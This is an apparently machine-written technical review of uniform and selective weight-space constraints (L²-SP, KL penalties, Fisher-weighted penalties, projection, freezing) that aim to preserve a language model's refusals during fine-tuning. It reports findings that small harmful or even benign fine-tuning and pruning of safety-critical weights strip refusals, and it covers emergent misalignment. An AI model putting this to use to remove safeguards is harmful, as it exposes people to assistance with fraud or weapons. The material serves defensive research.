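# Constraining only the alignment-critical directions of a model's weights, compared with uniform constraints

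## What is being protected, and what a weight-space constraint is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. They first pretrain the model on a huge body of text, then post-train it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into fine-tuning on example instructions, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. During post-training the model also learns to decline requests for help with things like fraud and weapons. In the literature on weight constraints, "alignment" and "safety" mostly refer to this refusal behaviour, although both words have wider senses elsewhere.

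Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. A company might fine-tune a model to write in its house style. The extra training can also undo behaviour the model learned earlier, including refusals. A uniform constraint tries to prevent this by keeping the whole model near its starting point. A selective constraint instead restricts movement only along the directions in weight space that are estimated to matter for aligned behaviour. If safety takes up only a small part of that space, protecting it should interfere very little with learning the new task, but this depends on finding the right directions and on those directions remaining right as the weights change.

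### Refusals weaken even after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After one pass over Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

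Those models are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, training each version for only 200 steps on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs on the seven main models, while training on school maths problems (GSM8K) or medical exam questions mostly did not. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where maths training raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

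Fine-tuning on maths data may not be safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial loss of safety in two models after fine-tuning on GSM8K, but Cao and colleagues found no such loss in one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same dataset. Differences in training recipe or grading probably explain the conflict. Chance also plays a part, since changing the random seed with the same model and data could shift harmful compliance by as much as 26 points.

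These models can apparently still recognise a harmful request. Cao and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the internal states of each aligned model, froze it, and applied it to the fine-tuned versions. In all 138, it still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the last token of the request. Fine-tuning weakens the step from recognition to refusal, which seems to be shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that aligned and unaligned models differ mainly in the first few tokens of their answers. Six gradient steps on harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 1.5% to 87.9%.

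### Updates, directions and subspaces

A model's weights can be written as one long column of n numbers, θ. For a 7-billion-parameter model, n is about 7 billion. The reference model, θ₀, is the model at the start of the training in question, and the update is the difference Δ = θ − θ₀. Qi and colleagues wrote fine-tuning this way, as a search for the Δ that makes the desired answers most likely under the weights θ₀ + Δ. That objective does not include refusals, so it does not penalise losing them.

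A direction is a vector u of length one that specifies a change to all the weights in fixed proportions. The amount of the update Δ that lies along it is uᵀΔ. A subspace consists of all linear combinations of a set of directions. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions, the projector onto their subspace is P = UUᵀ. Then PΔ is the part of the update inside the subspace, (I − P)Δ is the rest, and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of Δ. The simplest example is the subspace of changes to a chosen set of individual weights, where P is a diagonal matrix with ones for the chosen weights and zeros elsewhere.

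Most methods work on one weight matrix W at a time, because the vector of all the weights is unwieldy. The standard tool is singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. Keeping the r largest gives the best rank-r approximation of W, and the first r columns of U define a projector onto their span.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses the same idea of rank to reduce the compute needed for training. It leaves W unchanged and trains an addition to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. With rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA limits the rank of the update but not its direction, so it doesn't specifically protect refusals. Most of the damaged models of Cao and colleagues were rank-16 LoRA models, though full fine-tuning on the same data did even more harm.

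### The pruning result

The main evidence for a small safety-critical region comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. In the Llama2-chat models, they scored every weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on a set of refusals. The size of that product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed the same score on ordinary instructions, then set to zero the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

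Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way raised the success rate of harmful requests to nearly 100%, while average accuracy on six standard language tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. A version based on singular value decomposition needed to remove fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix, or about 2.5%.

In control experiments by Wei and colleagues, removing the weights with the lowest safety scores left accuracy largely intact and made the model slightly harder to attack. Removing 10% of the weights at random hurt both accuracy and safety. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores without first excluding those that ordinary tasks also use, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Safety and general ability evidently rely on many of the same weights, and the small safety region appears only after those shared weights are excluded.

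Two findings limit how far this result can be used. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the scoring with ten different safety datasets and measured the overlap between the resulting regions, where 1 means identical. For the two scores that Wei and colleagues used, overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, and it fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 when the weights needed for ordinary tasks were excluded. So which weights fall in the 3% depends partly on the dataset. The original paper also reported that freezing the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning gave almost no protection except with the smallest training sets. Pruning shows that refusals need these weights, but freezing them doesn't guarantee that refusals survive, since training may bypass them by changing other weights.

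### One formula for all the constraints

Pruning treats each weight as either critical or not, whereas the Fisher information matrix F measures sensitivity on a continuous scale. F is the average of ggᵀ over prompts and the model's own answers, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weights. If uᵀFu is large for a direction u in weight space, a small step along u changes the model's output probabilities a lot. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment-sensitive subspace as the span of the leading eigenvectors of F, computed on examples of the behaviour to be kept. For a model with 7 billion weights, F would have about 49 quintillion entries, so practical methods approximate it, often by its diagonal alone.

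Nearly every method in this field then minimises some version of

L_task(θ₀ + Δ) + ½ΔᵀAΔ

where L_task is the loss on the new training data and the matrix A sets the price of moving in each direction. With A = λI the price is the same everywhere, and the penalty is just squared distance from the reference model times λ/2. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) recommends this penalty, under the name L²-SP, as the standard baseline for fine-tuning. With A = λF the price follows sensitivity. With A = λP only movement inside a chosen subspace costs anything, and as λ grows without limit the penalty turns into a ban, PΔ = 0.

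A toy model with two weights makes the difference concrete. Suppose refusals depend heavily on the first weight and hardly at all on the second, so that F is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, and P keeps only the first weight. Compare two updates of equal length:

| Choice of A | Penalty on Δ = (0.1, 2) | Penalty on Δ = (2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| λI (uniform) | 2.005λ | 2.005λ |
| λF (by sensitivity) | 0.52λ | 200λ |
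| λP (chosen subspace) | 0.005λ | 2λ |

The uniform penalty is the same for both updates, although the left one is harmless and the right one is ruinous. Both selective penalties are larger for the ruinous update, but they rely on the estimate being right. If refusals actually depend on the second weight, the left update is the ruinous one, and the λP penalty barely restrains it, whereas the uniform penalty still would.

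F can also serve either approach, depending on which prompts are used to compute it. F computed on harmful requests picks out directions that matter for refusal, while F computed on prompts of every kind approximates a KL penalty on the model's outputs in general, which is a uniform constraint. In both cases, the approximation is local. *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2020) points out that a quadratic approximation to an old loss gets worse as the weights move away, and Springer and colleagues argue that training tends to curve into the sensitive directions even when its first steps avoid them.

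### Where the idea came from

The weighted penalty predates chat models. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) used it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* to help networks learn tasks in sequence without forgetting earlier ones. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds the penalty ½λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)². This is the formula above with A = λF, keeping only the diagonal of F. They described the penalty as a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

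Their test case was a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Plain training forgot the old task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much more of it but left the network unable to learn the next task properly. When F set the strength of the penalty on each weight, the network managed both. This result is the original argument for selectivity. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting, though it slightly impairs learning of new tasks. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* found no gain from adding Fisher weights to its distance penalty, but it measured accuracy on the new task rather than retention of the old one.

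Kirkpatrick and colleagues also added noise to the weights of a network that played an Atari game, using only directions that should have had no effect according to F. Performance still suffered, about as much as it did under noise that was only scaled down in the important directions. The Fisher estimate had underestimated the importance of some weights.

### Two jobs for the same constraint

Researchers use the same formula to protect either safety or general ability. When a developer teaches an aligned model a new task and wants to keep it safe, L_task is the loss on the new task and A protects refusals. When a developer trains a capable model to be safer and wants to keep its general ability, L_task is the loss on safety data and A protects skills such as maths and coding.

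The loss of ability in that second setting is the alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for reasoning models as the drop in average reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score did not fall. The tax can be large. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one safety dataset and 21.2% on another, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This method does not constrain the weights, so it is a strong baseline for any weight constraint meant to reduce the tax.

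In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measure how unsafe reasoning models are, then retrain one for safety. During retraining, a constraint that pulls every weight towards its starting value with equal strength helps preserve the model's maths scores.

### How researchers measure safety and ability

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives the usual modern method, which is to run the model on a fixed set of harmful requests, have another language model judge each reply, and divide the number judged unsafe by the total. The rate depends on how replies are judged. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a recognisable refusal phrase as a success, so a garbled reply could count as a successful attack. Qi and colleagues, in the 2024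 paper on shallow alignment, use "attack success rate" only for deliberate attacks and "harmfulness rate" when there is no attack.

The harmfulness score runs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful), and papers report its average over all test requests. This average can be low even when many replies are fully harmful. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca averaged only 1.79, although roughly one reply in six scored 5.

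Misalignment rate measures a different failure, emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples produces bad behaviour on unrelated questions. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, follow the common convention of counting a reply as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also requires the reply to fall outside the subject of the training data. Domingues and colleagues show that two models with the same misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways.

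Task accuracy is the most straightforward of the measures. Sun and colleagues check the final answer for maths and run the program for code.

Safety figures from different papers are hard to compare. Latif and colleagues found that turning on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-1.7B raised its unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% without changing any weights. A gap of that size between two constraint methods means little unless both were measured with the same judge, prompts and decoding settings.

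## The uniform baseline: weight distance, KL penalties and trust regions

A selective constraint requires the extra work of estimating the critical directions first. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how well the simpler, uniform constraints already perform. Some of these measure how far the weights have moved, and others measure how far the model's outputs have moved. Some limit the total distance from the reference model, while others limit only the size of each step. Limiting only the step size is a safety concern because many small steps can add up to a large drift.

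### Distance in weight space

The L²-SP penalty on squared distance, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², has the gradient λ(θ − θ₀). With learning rate α, each update takes the usual step on the new task and also moves every weight a fraction λα of the way back to its starting value in θ₀. Ordinary weight decay moves the weights towards zero in the same way. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* found L²-SP much more effective than ordinary weight decay for fine-tuning, and useful even when combined with early stopping.

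With LoRA the two rules are nearly the same. The trained addition starts at zero, so shrinking it moves the model back towards the reference. Many LoRA runs therefore already include a uniform constraint, though it is usually negligible. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.01, each step reduces the distance from the reference by a millionth.

L²-SP penalizes movement equally in every direction, but it reduces movement most where the task loss curves least. Suppose the task loss is quadratic, with curvature h along some direction. Under L²-SP with penalty strength λ, the final movement along that direction is h/(h + λ) times what it would be without the penalty. With λ = 1, 91% of the movement remains where h = 10, but only 9% where h = 0.1. The penalty therefore mostly removes movement that hardly helps the new task. If the model's refusals depend on the directions that help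 the new task most, L²-SP does little to preserve those refusals.

A penalty doesn't guarantee any particular distance either. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, replaced it with a hard limit. They set a radius γ for each layer, and whenever a layer's weight matrix W moved further than γ from its starting value W₀, they scaled the change back:

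W ← W₀ + (W − W₀) · min(1, γ/‖W − W₀‖)

For linear models, a penalty on weight distance and a hard limit on it are interchangeable. Gouk and colleagues showed that the two are not equivalent in deep networks, and the hard limit gave better results in their experiments. Results also improved when they measured distance by the largest row sum of absolute changes instead of Euclidean distance. So even a uniform constraint requires choosing how to measure the size of a change.

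A proximal term, (ρ/2)‖θ − θₖ‖², has the same form as L²-SP, but θₖ is a recent checkpoint. The two are identical if the checkpoint never changes. If it changes at every step, minimising the term plus a linear approximation of the loss gives θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − (1/ρ)∇L(θₖ), which is gradient descent with learning rate 1/ρ. The term then limits only how fast the weights move, so total drift can keep growing. Lisa, a defence that alternates between safety data and task data, uses a proximal term in each phase.

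### Distance in outputs

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same answers:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

It is zero when they are identical. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model π_θ is trained to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π_θ‖π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model. Lambert describes the usual calculation. The current model writes an answer, both models compute the log-probability of each token in it, and the summed difference is an estimate of the KL. The penalty therefore covers only the prompts in the training set and the answers that the current model gives to them.

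This direction of KL is large when the current model favours answers that the reference model would almost never give. The best model under this objective is π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward. With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The penalty therefore sets how much reward an unusual answer needs to become likely, but it rarely rules one out, so the model will still give harmful answers if the reward for them is high enough.

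Supervised fine-tuning involves no sampled answers. There, the KL penalty compares the two models' predictions for each token of the training examples.

### Limits on each step

A noisy gradient can also change the model so much in a single reinforcement learning step that training collapses. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO; Schulman et al., 2015) maximises expected improvement subject to KL(π_t‖π_θ) ≤ ε, where π_t is the model that generated the latest batch of answers. This is a hard limit, but it is measured from a new π_t at each step, so the total change over training can exceed it.

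Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) replaces this with a rule that takes less computation. It multiplies the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability under π_t by an estimate of how much better than expected the answer was, and ignores any gain from pushing the ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a good token that had a probability of 0.10 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.12. But the ratio is measured from the updated probabilities in each new batch, so a harmful continuation with a probability of 1% could in principle rise to 95% over 25 batches without ever exceeding the limit, since 1.2²⁵ is about 95.

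PPO's limit often has no effect. Lambert explains that many teams take only one gradient step per batch, so the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping never applies. The Tülu 3 developers used four updates per batch for their 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but one for the 405-billion model. Many developers of reasoning models, including those behind Magistral and Skywork OR-1, have also dropped the KL penalty so that the model can explore further during long runs. A run that takes one step per batch and has no KL penalty has no working limit on either kind of drift.

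| Constraint | What it measures | Measured from | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L²-SP | Weights | Reference model | Total drift, softly |
| Radius for each layer | Weights | Reference model | Total drift, strictly |
| Proximal term | Weights | Recent checkpoint | Each step or phase, softly |
| KL penalty | Outputs | Reference model | Total drift, softly |
| TRPO | Outputs | Model that wrote the batch | Each step, strictly |
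| PPO clipping | Outputs | Model that wrote the batch | Each batch, loosely |

The two kinds of limit can also conflict. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, point out that standard training confines the model to the overlap between a region around the reference model and a region around the current one, and that this overlap shrinks as the current model moves away from the reference. They instead used a weighted sum of two KL penalties, one for each model, which amounts to a single penalty measured from a blend of the two. On a helpfulness task, the resulting model beat the reference model in 88.4% of comparisons, against 80.9% for standard PPO. At larger distances from the reference model, it also earned more reward for the same KL. The comparison doesn't show how refusals are affected when the penalty is measured from a blend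 that moves partly with the current model.

### What uniform constraints cost

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, give the clearest demonstration of how a uniform weight penalty can fail. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, to recognise clipart, then tested it on clipart and other styles of image, such as photographs and sketches. They compared L²-SP, a uniform penalty, with their own method, selective projection decay, which pulls a layer back only when the current gradient shows that moving it further from its starting point would raise the task loss.

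| Method | Distance moved | Accuracy on clipart (%) | Accuracy on other styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.91 | 41.34 |
| L²-SP, λ = 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.90 | 41.13 |
| L²-SP, λ = 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.74 | 37.20 |
| L²-SP, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.25 | 14.90 |
| Selective projection decay, λ = 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.67 | 45.27 |

L²-SP kept the model close to its starting point but did not improve its performance on other styles, and the strongest setting ruined the model. At the same distance of 0.34, the selective method did about four points better than L²-SP on other styles. Performance evidently depends on which layers move as well as how far they move in total.

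L²-SP doesn't always do badly. When Tian and colleagues trained a different network to label the regions of an image, L²-SP raised accuracy on corrupted images from 44.0 to 56.7, and the selective method reached 60.1. These experiments also differ quite a bit from the alignment case, because the selective method chooses whole layers by their effect on the new task, without estimating what the old behaviour depends on.

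In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless, and compared uniform constraints for preserving its other abilities. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined throughout, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Early stopping, LoRA, and penalties on weight distance and output changes all reduced the damage, but also reduced the reward.

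The best trade-off came from model averaging, which needs no constraint during training. Lin and colleagues trained the model freely and then took a weighted average of its weights before and after, θ₀ + αΔ, where Δ is the change from training and α is between 0 and 1. This beat nearly every other method across a range of settings, and they report a similar result against a KL penalty under PPO. Averaging is itself uniform, since it shrinks the update by the same factor in every direction. They improved on it by choosing a separate α for each block of layers, which makes it slightly selective. Any selective method that aims to preserve general ability should therefore be compared with plain averaging, which takes almost no extra compute.

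### Why a KL penalty is already selective about weights

A KL penalty treats all changes in output probability alike, whether they affect a refusal or the choice of a comma, but it penalizes changes to some weights more than others. A short derivation shows why. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y and p_Δ(y) its probability after the update Δ. Then KL(p₀‖p_Δ) is the average of log p₀(y) − log p_Δ(y) over answers drawn from the reference model.

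1. Expand the second term around the reference weights: log p_Δ(y) ≈ log p₀(y) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ. Here g is the gradient of the log-probability and H is its matrix of second derivatives.
2. Subtract and average over answers. This leaves KL ≈ −(average of g)ᵀΔ − ½Δᵀ(average of H)Δ.
3. The average of g is zero. Since g = ∇p/p, its average is Σ∇p, which is the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.
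4. The average of H is −F. Differentiating g gives H = ∇²p/p − ggᵀ. The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before, and the average of ggᵀ is the Fisher information matrix F.

The result, averaged over prompts, is

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

The other direction, KL(p_Δ‖p₀), gives the same expression at this order. A KL penalty of strength β is therefore approximately the general quadratic penalty with A = βF. TRPO uses the same approximation to compute its steps. It moves in the direction F⁻¹g_J, where g_J is the gradient of expected reward, so it takes longer steps along weight directions that affect the outputs less.

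The approximation is accurate only for small weight changes. In a model with a single weight, equal to the log-odds of refusing, F = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal. At p = 0.9, F is 0.09. Lowering the weight by 0.5 from there takes p to 0.85, and the true KL is 0.013, close to the approximate value of 0.011. Lowering it by 3 instead takes p to 0.31, and the true KL is 0.77, but the approximation gives only 0.41. F is also very small when refusal is nearly certain. At p = 0.999 it is about 0.001, so the first movements away from a very confident refusal add almost nothing to the KL.

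What the penalty protects depends on the prompts used to compute F. In the earlier toy model with two weights, F on harmful requests had entries 100 and 0.01. Suppose the new task depends mainly on the second weight, so that F on task prompts has entries 0.01 and 100. The ruinous update Δ = (2, 0.1) then has a quadratic penalty of 200 on harmful requests but only 0.52 on task prompts, so a developer who measured the penalty only on task prompts would see little wrong.

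A KL penalty on task prompts may leave refusals unprotected. A penalty on harmful requests approximates a selective constraint without computing F or choosing a subspace, and needs only the reference model and a suitable set of prompts. When the training itself is for safety, a penalty on ordinary prompts can protect general ability in the same way.

Real models share many weights between tasks, which makes the danger smaller than in the toy model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026), as described by Lambert, found that KL measured only on the new task's data predicted how much performance on old tasks fell, with an R² of 0.96. It also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because the model trains on its own answers, which keeps each update near its current behaviour. However, the paper studied forgotten abilities, and refusals could behave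 differently because a harmless dataset may contain no request that triggers them.

### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of a KL penalty as a safety measure in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA on four sets of bad examples: code with hidden security flaws, and subtly harmful advice about law, medicine and security. They trained on 5,400 of the 6,000 examples in each set. The penalty, with a strength of 0.1, compared the current model with the original on these same training examples. This took little extra memory, because switching off the LoRA addition recovers the original model.

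They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data and had GPT-4o-mini rate the replies, using the usual thresholds for misalignment and coherence. A defence that stops the model from learning anything would easily pass this test, so they also measured how often the model gave bad answers in the domain it was trained on. High scores there count in a defence's favour, since the aim was to see whether it prevents misalignment outside that domain while still letting the model learn the behaviour in the training data.

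| Training data | Broad: no defence | Broad: KL penalty | Broad: selected data | Narrow: no defence | Narrow: KL penalty | Narrow: selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.80 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 0.79 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 21.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 52.35 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.26 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 18.23 |

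The figures compare percentages of misaligned replies. The KL penalty removed over 90% of broad misalignment on every dataset, although it covered only the training prompts. It also made replies more coherent, but it cut narrow learning by half or more on three datasets and by about a third on medical advice.

How well the penalty reduces broad misalignment while preserving narrow learning depends on its strength. On code, a strength of 0.03 reduced broad misalignment to 0.54% and left narrow learning almost unchanged at 50.23%. No setting achieved both on legal advice. At 0.03, broad misalignment was still 18.38%, and at 0.3, both broad misalignment and narrow learning were gone. These are single runs, and the legal result at a strength of 0.1 appears as 2.21% in one set of results and 2.96% in another, which gives some idea of the noise.

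Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty obstructs harmless learning. In one task they redefined the arithmetic operators, for example by swapping plus and times, so that 4 + 2 equals 8. On the three versions with changed meanings, ordinary fine-tuning got 30% to 38% of the problems right. With the penalty, the scores were 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. When the operators kept their normal meanings, the score was higher with the penalty than with ordinary fine-tuning.

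In the other task, the model answered questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It got none right before training, 41.60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.55% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. The improvement from the penalty is probably more than chance, since five repeats of ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.68% with a standard deviation of 0.71 points. The original model presumably assigns a very high probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2 and makes no comparably strong predictions in Faroese, which may explain why the same penalty blocked learning on the arithmetic task but helped with Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues do not establish how often real tasks resemble the arithmetic one.

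Under reinforcement learning, accuracy fell steadily as the penalty grew stronger. Without a penalty, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Accuracy after training was 87.7% with a penalty strength of 0.1, 78.3% with 0.3, and 61.3% with 1.0, which is below the 66.3% before training. Each setting was run with three random seeds.

The study tested two other defences besides the KL penalty. One penalised changes in the model's internal activations instead of its outputs, and it had almost no effect on either broad or narrow misalignment. The results barely changed even at a hundred times the strength, so the penalty may have been too weak, and this is poor evidence against constraining activations in general. The other, preventive steering, is closer to a selective method. It adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training,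 so that training pushes the weights less in that direction. It reduced broad misalignment to between 0.08% and 1.75%, but its strongest setting cut accuracy to 38.3% in the maths experiment, so targeting a single direction doesn't guarantee less harm to performance.

The KL penalty's protection may also be short-lived. According to earlier work that Kaczér and colleagues cite, a little more training without the penalty is enough for misalignment to spread again. Their own main tests measured emergent misalignment, not refusal of harmful requests, so they don't establish whether a KL penalty on task data would preserve refusals.

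### Mixing in data instead

Kaczér and colleagues recommend adding examples of good behaviour to the training data and leaving the loss function unchanged. Adding 5% randomly chosen harmless examples cut broad misalignment to between 0.58% and 4.42%, but larger amounts made replies less coherent. They therefore kept only examples whose answers several deliberately misaligned models predicted much less well than the original model did. To keep the test fair, they never used a misaligned model trained on the dataset they were defending against. They also dropped answers that opened with a refusal, because too many of these made the model incoherent on general questions.

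With 5% of selected data, broad misalignment on the 7-billion-parameter model was lower than with the KL penalty on all four datasets, and narrow learning was not reduced. The model also learned the redefined operators as well as it did under ordinary fine-tuning. Scoring the candidates takes little compute per run if many runs use the same scores. Kaczér and colleagues estimate about 0.7 GPU-hours of scoring for 100 fine-tuning runs that take 80 GPU-hours in total. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, however, 5% of selected data left more broad misalignment than the KL penalty on three of the four datasets, and it took 50% to bring misalignment below 0.5% on all four.

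In another variant, the original model wrote the answers to the added prompts. This is close to a KL penalty, because the average loss on answers drawn from the original model equals KL(π₀‖π_θ) plus a constant. Training on them therefore penalises drift on the added prompts instead of on the bad examples. With 5% of such data, broad misalignment on the smaller model fell to between 0.79% and 4.50%, somewhat worse overall than with the ordinary KL penalty, but narrow learning stayed at the level of the undefended model on every dataset. Much of the reduction in narrow learning under the KL penalty in these experiments seems to have come from the prompts it covered.

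## Building a selective constraint: penalty, projection or freezing

Suppose some method has already identified the directions to protect and given them as a projector P = UUᵀ. A developer can then penalise movement along those directions, remove that movement from every update, or train only parameters that cannot move the weights along them. At their strictest, all three approaches enforce PΔ = 0. They differ in what happens when the new task requires movement along a protected direction, and in how they interact with the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

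### Penalising movement along protected directions

The penalty version sets A = λP in the general formula, which adds (λ/2)‖PΔ‖² to the task loss. It works like L²-SP, except that the pull of λα at each step acts only on the protected part of the update.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply a penalty of this kind to LoRA updates. They estimate one direction in which the model can move safely and penalise movement at right angles to it, so their protected subspace is very large. Safety improved as the penalty strength λ rose, and accuracy on the new task held up until λ passed 10, so they recommend values between 0.1 and 10, with a default of 1. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on news classification with 10% harmful examples mixed in, the penalty cut the share of unsafe replies from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy at 84.3%.

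A penalty adds one term to the loss and works with any optimiser. If a task needs a change along a protected direction, the weights can still move some way along it. Like L²-SP, though, a penalty sets no firm limit on drift. An optimiser that rescales gradients also rescales the penalty's gradient, so over a short run the penalty's effective strength can be quite different from λ.

Applying the pull directly to the weights after each step avoids that rescaling. If λα = 1, the pull becomes a projection because it removes the whole protected part. Tian and colleagues use the same link between penalty and projection for the uniform penalty, where one step of L²-SP matches a projection onto a ball of some radius around the reference model.

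### Removing the protected part of each update

Projection replaces each update δ with (I − P)δ, which removes the component along the protected directions. If P stays fixed, the total weight change Δ satisfies PΔ = 0 throughout training. There is no penalty strength to tune, and the main settings are how many directions to protect and in which layers.

For a weight matrix, the side of the projection matters. Multiplying a change ΔW on the right by a projector leaves the layer's response to protected inputs as it was. Multiplying on the left stops the layer from writing anything new along protected outputs. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, do both:

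ΔW ← (I − U_kU_kᵀ) ΔW (I − V_kV_kᵀ)

Here U_k and V_k hold the left and right singular directions with the k largest singular values of the original matrix. The method protects 99% of the directions in every attention and feed-forward matrix and leaves the embeddings and normalisation layers free. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, only 41 directions remain free on each side, so the update has 41 × 41 = 1,681 free parameters out of 16.8 million, far fewer than a rank-16 LoRA.

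The model still learned with projection, reaching an average task accuracy of 75.7% across four subjects, compared with 75.8% for ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B. Its average score on five general tests fell from 81.0 to 37.6 without projection, but only to 79.6 with it. On a finance dataset, retention improved steadily as Chavan and colleagues protected more directions, and task accuracy also rose until it dipped at the 99% setting. For one combination of a smaller model and a science dataset, that setting left too little room to learn, so they had to lower it to 90%.

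These experiments protect the largest directions of the weights, regardless of their function, and measure general ability. They show that a hard projection can leave a model enough freedom to learn, but not that refusals would survive, which depends on protecting the directions that produce them.

### Freezing coefficients

Freezing starts by rewriting the update as Δ = Uc + Vd, where the columns of V span everything outside the protected subspace. Training changes d and holds c at zero. Freezing can reach the same models as projection, but the optimiser never updates c, so c cannot drift from zero. For a whole language model, V would be far too large to store, so in practice developers freeze individual weights or whole layers, where the coefficients are the weights themselves, or build the restriction into a LoRA module.

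Freezing weights or layers is easy to implement, but training can still weaken safety by changing the weights left unfrozen, as Wei and colleagues found when they froze safety-critical weights. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar for layers in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Freezing helped preserve refusals when the data contained a handful of harmful examples, but a hundred such examples removed refusal almost completely in all six models tested.

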